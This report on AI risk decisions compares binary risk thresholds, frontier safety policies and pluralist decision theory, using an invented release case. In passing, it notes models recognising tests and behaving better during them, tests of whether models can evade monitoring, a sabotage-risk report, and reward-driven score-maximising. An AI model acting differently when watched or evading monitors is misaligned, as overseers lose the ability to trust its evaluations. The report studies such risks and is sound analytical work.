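# AI risk decisions under conflicting values: non-binary and pluralist frameworks

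## What conflicts in an AI risk decision, and what "non-binary" can mean

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether it is acceptable. Developers, regulators and outside evaluators do this before decisions such as whether to release a new model. The simplest rule for such a decision is a binary threshold, a single cut-off on a measure of risk or capability with one action for each side. A developer following this rule releases a model that falls below the cut-off and holds back one that falls above it.

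Many decisions fit this rule badly. One option may serve medical research and another public safety, and the evidence about the danger may be mixed. Philosophers, logicians, decision theorists and engineers have proposed frameworks for such choices, under labels such as "non-binary" and "pluralist". These labels cover several unrelated ideas, and the conflicts that the frameworks address also differ in kind.

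### The stages of a risk assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in dividing risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose a developer has a language model that can answer questions about biology. In planning, the developer decides which harms to consider and how much risk to accept. In identification, it looks for ways harm could occur, such as an untrained person using the model's advice to make a pathogen. In analysis, it estimates the likelihood and severity of that event, and in evaluation it compares the estimate with the criteria set in planning. If the risk is too high, the developer adds mitigations, such as filters on the training data or limits on who can use the model, and evaluates again. Once the remaining risk is acceptable, the developer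 decides how to deploy the model. This is more than a yes-or-no choice, because the developer can also release the model gradually, admit only some users, or wait.

The standards differ on what a risk is. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. On the narrower definition, a model's benefits are not part of its risk and have to be considered later, when someone chooses between deployment options. Ziosi and colleagues, who work mainly from the narrower definition, list that choice among their open problems, since nobody has settled which decision methods suit competing objectives when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to measure.

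Value judgements also enter well before the final choice. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) examines these judgements in the European Union's AI Act. An assessor of discrimination risk must choose a concept of fairness, a way to measure it, a way to add up different harms, and an acceptable level of risk, and facts alone can't settle any of these choices.

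### Four sources of conflict

A risk decision can be hard even when nobody disagrees, because one person can care about more than one thing. Brian Hie, a researcher at Stanford, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, reports Hie as saying that newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, and that these versions could also create new toxins. A person who wants the cancer drugs and fears the toxins has conflicting values.

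People may also hold different values. In the same article, biosecurity experts who tested chatbots thought the safeguards were too weak, while other scientists warned that tighter limits could hold back drug discovery. The two groups may disagree partly about facts, such as how much a chatbot helps an attacker. But they could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much medical progress a given reduction in danger is worth. It then matters who decides. Under the AI Act, as Orwat and colleagues point out, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance with the law, so a company may make value choices for the people its product affects.

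Conflicting evidence is a separate problem, illustrated by two studies from February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading language models without the usual safety classifiers. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts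 on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

The results are compatible, because one study measured laboratory work and the other measured answers on a screen. They still point an assessor toward opposite conclusions, because neither answers the assessor's question of whether the model would help someone carry out an attack. Even the laboratory trial alone is consistent with both views. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

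Later work has not settled the question. The research organisations SecureBio and RAND examined transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The trial is therefore less reassuring about newer models, which may give better advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and cites a finding that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

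The words used to describe risk can also be vague. On the standard account, given in Varzi's *Vagueness* (2003), a term is vague if it has borderline cases. Some people are clearly bald and some clearly are not, and for the rest no exact number of hairs settles the matter. "Dangerous" works the same way. OpenAI's safety framework partly addresses this with numbers, defining "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it would "significantly increase" existing routes to such harm, and the "Critical" level if it poses a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company's risk tolerances as vague and lacking probabilities. Even if everyone accepted the figure of 1.4 from the laboratory trial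 as exact, they could still disagree over whether it is a significant increase, and no further experiment would settle the disagreement.

These problems call for different remedies. Better experiments can narrow a dispute over evidence. A sharper definition can remove vagueness, but someone has to choose where to draw the line, and that choice may reopen a dispute over values. People who disagree about values can vote or bargain. These remedies do little for a single assessor torn between cures and safety, who would still face the choice even with all the facts known and every term defined.

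### Four senses of "non-binary"

A framework can depart from the binary threshold in the actions it permits, the truth values it assigns to statements, the relations it allows between options, or the number of basic values it is based on. Each of these departures can occur without the others.

The plainest departure is an extra action. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. It builds on Yao's three-way decision model, in which the choices are to accept, defer or reject. The operator puts a cost on each mistake: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. The right response costs nothing. Suppose an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and let *q* be the probability that it is clear. The expected cost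 of each action, meaning its average cost weighted by probability, is then:

- carry out: 20(1 − *q*)
- ask: *q* + 2(1 − *q*)
- refuse: 4*q*

Carrying out the instruction has the lowest expected loss when *q* is above 18/19 (about 0.95), refusing has the lowest when *q* is below 2/5, and in between the robot should ask. Apart from its three actions, the scheme is conventional. Each instruction is either unsafe or not, all losses are measured on one scale, and any action is better than, worse than or equal to any other.

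A many-valued logic lets a statement have truth values other than true and false. An assessor could use one to hold that "the model is dangerous" is true to degree 0.7, which measures how far the statement is true, not the probability that it is true. If the assessor then applied the rule that a developer withholds any model whose degree exceeds 0.5, the decision would still be yes or no. People worried about vague words also don't have to adopt such a logic, since *Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists degrees of truth as only one of several popular theories of vagueness.

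The next sense concerns how options compare. People usually assume that either one option is better than the other or the two are equally good. Some philosophers think two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang has proposed parity as a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equally good, for some hard cases. Both views are compatible with ordinary two-valued logic and with a choice between only two actions. They may not require more than one value either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports Chang's suggestion, which draws on John Stuart Mill, that a single value can have both quantity and quality. Two pleasures might then fail to compare even if pleasure were the only thing that mattered.

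Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. Monism holds that there is one ultimate value, such as well-being, and that other things are good because they contribute to it. Elinor Mason's *Value Pluralism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) distinguishes pluralism about basic values, called foundational pluralism, from pluralism about everyday choices. Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, so the dispute is over foundational pluralism. For example, an assessor who tracks privacy, health and jobs only as sources of well-being is a pluralist about everyday choices but a monist about basic values.

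Pluralists such as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue that a person who makes the right choice can still reasonably regret losing what the rejected option would have brought. That would be odd if the options differed only in how much of the same thing they offered. The monist Thomas Hurka replies with a choice between giving ten units of pleasure to one person and five to another. Giving the ten is better, but the second person then gets nothing, which is a real loss to regret. Mason doubts that this reply is enough, because on the monist's own view only the amount of pleasure matters morally, and the chooser has picked the larger amount. Monists also object that a bare list of values doesn't explain why those things are values. Patricia Marino answers that if values are plural, the true explanation mentions several of them, even if a shorter list is more appealing.

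A risk assessor does not need to settle whether monism or pluralism is correct. Monists may recommend that people decide by several separate values if that leads to better results by the monist's own standard, so a company that scores benefit and harm separately has not committed to either view. Pluralists can still rank options. Values are incommensurable if they share no common unit of measurement, but Chang points out that options can be compared without one, since a person can correctly judge that one option is better without being able to measure by how much. A developer could believe that privacy and safety are separate basic values and still rank every option and enforce a single cut-off between two actions.

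Pluralism about values is distinct from disagreement between people, though the two are easy to confuse. Monists, who think there is only one basic value, can disagree about what it is, and one person can hold several basic values without disagreeing with anyone. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most do not define values. It describes pluralism as recognising that values are culturally relative. Mason keeps pluralism and disagreement separate, which is more useful for risk decisions.

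### The release case

The release case is an invented example, with invented numbers, that combines these difficulties in one decision. A company has finished a new model and can release it to everyone, release it to a limited group of users, or delay. Either release brings benefits whether or not the model is dangerous, but also brings harm if it is.

| Option | Benefit | Harm if the model is not dangerous | Harm if the model is dangerous |
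|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | 0 | 200 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limited release keeps 60% of the benefit of general release and 20% of the harm, so it is better on both counts than a midpoint between general release and delay. Delay scores zero throughout, so its score excludes the value of anything the company might learn while it waits.

The case also depends on *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, and *w*, the number of benefit points that one point of harm cancels. The company's best estimate of *p* is 0.08, but the evidence is mixed enough that a careful assessor could defend any figure from 0.02 to 0.20. This report sets *w* to 1 unless stated otherwise, though people argue for values from 1 to 3. At *w* = 3, the 200 points of harm from limited release would cancel 600 points of benefit.

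Each source of conflict corresponds to part of this set-up. Benefit and harm give a single assessor reasons for opposite decisions. People with different values disagree about *w*, and some value pluralists would object to having a *w* at all, because they think benefit and harm share no common unit. The range for *p* reflects the conflicting evidence. The table treats danger as all or nothing, which hides the vagueness of the word "dangerous".

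Any framework for such decisions has to establish which option the company should take and why. The company cannot avoid all three options, because doing nothing means delaying, so a framework that leaves two of them unranked needs a further rule for choosing between them.

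## Binary risk thresholds: how they work and where they strain

To use a binary threshold, the company in the release case would have to choose what to measure and then get a result clear enough to compare with the limit.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Compute is easy to measure and forecast but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

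A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Developers can test for this, but the danger also depends on who can use the model, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer might require that its model raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a billion dollars by no more than one percentage point. People ultimately care about risk, but it is the hardest of these quantities to estimate.

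Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

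Under an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company assessed whether a model's capabilities had reached a threshold and then whether its safeguards met the required standard. Depending on the results, it either continued with deployment and further scaling or restricted them. Crossing a threshold therefore did not automatically ban a model. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it kept offering the affected models but added filters to block content related to chemical and biological weapons.

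In the release case, suppose the company holds back any model whose probability of being dangerous, *p*, is above 0.10. The best estimate is 0.08, so the company releases the model to everyone. But defensible estimates run from 0.02 to 0.20, and an assessor who preferred one near the top would hold the model back. The rule also makes no use of limited release, because *p* is the same however the company releases the model.

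A risk threshold works better here because the company can apply it to each option separately. Suppose the threshold is 50 points of expected harm (harm multiplied by its probability). At the best estimate, general release has 80 points and fails, while limited release has 16 and passes. Limited release would pass even at *p* = 0.20, where it has 40 points. But delay also passes, and the threshold gives no reason to prefer limited release to delay because it ignores benefits. The figure of 50 is also arbitrary, although a company could derive a threshold from the benefits and harms at stake.

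### The aviation model

Aviation has one of the best-known risk thresholds. Under US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have one such failure about every 333 years. Nobody could check the rate by watching the fleet, so engineers have to calculate it from what they know about how parts fail.

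AI developers have much less to base risk estimates on. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents and that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Much of the danger also comes from people who would misuse a model. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold most of the intelligence about who might attack and how, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk.

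It's also unclear what would replace the flight-hour. Regulators of nuclear power count risk per reactor-year, and an AI company could count it per calendar year, but someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years. How strict a limit for AI was would also depend on how many kinds of harm it covered. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total.

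Other industries have no agreed risk limit that AI regulators could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Regulators accept probabilities ranging from one in a million per year, for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK, to one in 100 billion per year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, that measure would leave out much of the benefit people hope for, since a scientific advance may never appear in the developer's revenue.

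### Arguments for and against

Koessler and colleagues nonetheless want companies to define risk thresholds. A risk threshold directly concerns harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may concern a capability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also allow different dangers to be measured in the same unit. If a company measures both cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, it can hold both to the same standard and spend its safety budget accordingly. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this consistency from risk estimates alone, without setting risk thresholds.

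Setting a limit in advance commits a company to respond when its risk estimate exceeds that limit, whereas a company that only estimates risk can carry on whatever the result. The limit also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable all along. Regulators gain some flexibility too, since they can set the limit and let companies find the cheapest safeguards that meet it.

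The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. A company would first set a risk threshold, then map how a model could lead to harm and work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk threshold should still inform decisions, but not determine them. For example, exceeding it might oblige the company to notify its board or run more tests.

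Another objection is that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. Dividing the estimate this way would make the overall figure harder to manipulate, but the figure will still be poor if the assessors know little about their steps.

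Critics also compare AI to electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee or answer for all its uses. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can apply the threshold only to certain harms, such as single large disasters for which no other company in the supply chain could be held responsible.

The last objection is that setting an acceptable level of risk requires value judgments about how much a life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to state a limit openly, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. They also observe that risk thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, because they focus on outcomes and general welfare more than on procedures and individual liberties. Regulators can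 partly correct for this. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. But someone who thinks no benefit can justify violating a right will object to the use of thresholds as well as to the level chosen.

### What experts agreed on in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put many of these questions to experts in September and October 2024. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of the 379 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. Every question was optional, and only about 115 people answered the later ones. The team also held a public consultation.

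Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed one. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, such as deciding which models need scrutiny or whether to pause development. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. Most also thought a company should publicly disclose a breach. Participants expected conflicts of interest to distort the process, and saw the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk as a serious obstacle.

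The experts supported thresholds in general but did not agree on where to set them or what a company should do after a breach beyond reporting it, and a binary threshold has to specify both. They also disagreed about how to justify any particular limit, how many tiers there should be, and what else compute thresholds are good for.

Even the general support may be overstated. Schuett and colleagues did not ask participants whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are appropriate. Some participants raised doubts about this anyway.

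### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had clearly approached some risk thresholds but that it often could not tell whether they had passed them, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, the models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the same timing problem, since it appeared in February 2026 but tested models from mid-2025.

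The same difficulty arose outside biology. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on that judgement alone.

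When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. This protected its own models, but the company had also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade others. If a model crossed an important threshold, Anthropic planned to show the evidence to governments and rival developers and urge them to act. Its case is weak if it cannot say whether the model has crossed the threshold.

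Ambiguity was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy that month. It also said that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules, and that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels alone. For example, it cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. These other reasons have little to do with binary thresholds, since a company with perfect measurements and ten levels of risk would face the same politics and competitors. The rewrite is therefore only partial evidence against a single cut-off.

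The new policy keeps capability thresholds but weakens the link between crossing one and taking a particular action. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry standard if others don't. Earlier versions listed required controls, while the new one mostly calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

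Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this structure, but its promise to delay development now depends largely on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic has not matched those safeguards. Otherwise, it may pause but does not have to.

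This flexibility makes the policy harder to check. Under the old rules, outsiders could in principle check whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the listed safeguards were in place. Now they have to judge how good an argument is, and Anthropic accepts that developers may differ widely about what a good risk assessment is. The policy also lets the company defend a decision partly by arguing that other developers' models already create much of the risk, provided that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, approve the report. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if every company treats the risk from its rivals' expected behaviour as part of the background, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

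A numerical threshold can still leave the verdict unclear. Under its current policy, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July, and describes it as difficult to apply.

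Later in the year METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's progress with extensive access to the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. However, the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the interval runs from well below it to well above it.

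### OpenAI's third verdict

OpenAI ran into similar uncertainty in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. A model either meets this definition or does not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, but OpenAI did not classify Astra as Critical.

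Under this third verdict, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it introduced isolated test environments, limits on network access and closer monitoring. It continued its own evaluation and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

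More evidence then resolved the doubt, and OpenAI gave the finished model, GPT-6 Astra, a Critical rating. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute reported in "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" that the model had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported the rating. The test had no active defenders, and the model's safeguards were off. Evaluators cannot test biological risk as directly, because they cannot let a novice try to make a real weapon.

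Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution, which changed the rule. Suppose the company in the release case must hold back its model unless it can rule out that *p* is above 0.10. The defensible range extends to 0.20, so the company holds the model back, although its best estimate of 0.08 would have passed under the original rule. That may be wise when the possible harm is large. But the company can rule out almost nothing about a new model completely, so it now needs a second cut-off for how sure it has to be. Some industries avoid improvising in such cases by writing a middle band into the rule from the start.

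### One measure for every developer

If the trouble lies in tests that are hard to interpret, a more precise measure might help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probabilities *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on that it assigned to the *n* tokens that really did come next. Then

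log-perplexity = −(ln *r*₁ + ln *r*₂ + … + ln *r*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Developers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", because lowering it is the aim of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

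On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. A limit on perplexity could therefore guard against dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, which a capability threshold cannot do. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

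They might not have long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan compared loss with scores on a general index of capability. The table gives the figures for four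 OpenAI models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss. Compute limits have a similar weakness. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as the level at which companies had to notify the government. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

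Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and that developers' figures are hard to compare because they are based on different data. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the score. The two scientists therefore agree on most of the facts but differ over how much a limit should rely on a measure with these gaps.

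Kaplan's stronger argument is about how developers would respond to the limit. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to target it. Developers who could not lower their loss further would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on pretraining might even favour worse-behaved models. In Anthropic's recent tests, misalignment scores fell as pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan is cautious about this result because models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave better during them.

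Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed within the company. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up their research, and wait before using a new model to build its successor. These checks would cover more of the danger than loss does, but they can give conflicting results, as loss and the capability index do for GPT-4.5 and o3. Developers would then have to decide whether failing one check is enough to stop a model, or whether a good result on another can make up for it.

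## Expected utility theory with several values

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory works with any number of values, provided the chooser can make trade-offs among them. A good result on one measure can usually make up for a bad result on another, at a rate set by the chooser's preferences.

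### The axioms

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the theory from conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four of these axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
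- **Transitivity:** if the person likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, swapping A for B as one prize in a lottery never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prizes are.

If someone's preferences satisfy all four, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

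The points in the release case have to be utilities in this sense. The best outcome is general release of a safe model, at 100 points, and the worst is general release of a dangerous one, at 100 − 1,000 = −900. Delay, at 0, is nine-tenths of the way from the worst to the best. The company must therefore be indifferent between delaying and taking a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. If it would refuse the gamble, 1,000 points is too low for the harm.

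Completeness is the axiom pluralists dispute. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to live to sixty, without being indifferent between the two outcomes.

Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Many people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though they say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. Some defenders of the precautionary principle, the idea that decision-makers should err on the side of caution, nevertheless reject continuity. Bartha and DesRoches, for example, defend a theory that can give avoiding a catastrophe absolute priority over other goals. If the company gave absolute priority to avoiding harm, it would have to delay at any *p* above zero, even one in a trillion. Stefánsson objects that such a theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the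 harm comes in degrees.

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose there are 100 tickets, and people can choose $2,400 for certain or a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain $2,400. If the same 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many people switch to the $2,500. The switch violates independence, because in each choice those 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Lara Buchak's theory permits the switch by letting people differ in how far they will risk a bad outcome for the chance of a good one.

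Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but the company has no given value for *p*. In 1954, Leonard Savage proposed a related set of axioms for choices without known probabilities. Anyone whose choices satisfy these axioms acts as if they assigned a single probability to each event and a utility to each outcome.

### Combining several values into one utility

Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, set out how to apply the theory when a person has several objectives. Their approach is called multi-attribute utility theory. An attribute is a scale that measures how far an option achieves one objective, such as the number of deaths or the amount of electricity generated. In the simplest version, the additive form, the utility of an outcome is

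*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + … + *k*ₙ*u*ₙ

where each *u*ᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level of an attribute to 1 for the best, and the weights *k*ᵢ add up to 1.

A weight measures how much it matters to move an attribute from its worst level to its best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are. In the release case, benefit ranges from 0 to 100 points and harm from 0 to 1,000. At *w* = 1, removing all the harm is worth ten times as much as gaining all the benefit, so the weights are 10/11 (0.91) for harm and 1/11 (0.09) for benefit. Suppose the company then rules out general release. Benefit now ranges up to 60 and harm up to 200, so the weight on harm falls to 0.77, although nobody's values have changed. If the company kept the old weights by mistake, it would in effect be using *w* = 3 and would reject limited release once *p* passed 0.10, instead of the correct cut-off of 0.30.

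*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared ways of asking people for weights. When people rated the importance of each attribute directly, their weights did not change with its range. When the researchers asked about trade-offs or about moves from the worst level to the best, the weights did change, but less than they should have. A company that asks its staff to rate the importance of safety from 1 to 10 will therefore get numbers that it cannot safely use as weights.

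The additive form also requires that the attributes not interact. Imagine two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings both a benefit and a harm, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the same benefit, and tails brings only the same harm. Each gamble gives a 50% chance of the benefit and a 50% chance of the harm, so the additive form rates them equally. But someone who thinks harm is worse when nobody has gained anything from it would prefer the first gamble, and no choice of weights can represent that preference. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, call the failure to find genuinely independent criteria a serious trap for the unwary analyst.

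There is a more flexible form for such cases. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, starts from a weaker condition called utility independence: a person's ranking of gambles on one attribute does not depend on the level of the other. If this holds in both directions for two attributes, the utility must have the form

*u* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k* *k*₁*k*₂ *u*₁*u*₂

The last term captures the interaction between the two attributes and disappears when *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1. If they add up to less than 1, *k* is positive, and doing well on both attributes is worth more than the sum of doing well on each alone. If they add up to more than 1, *k* is negative, and success on one partly substitutes for success on the other.

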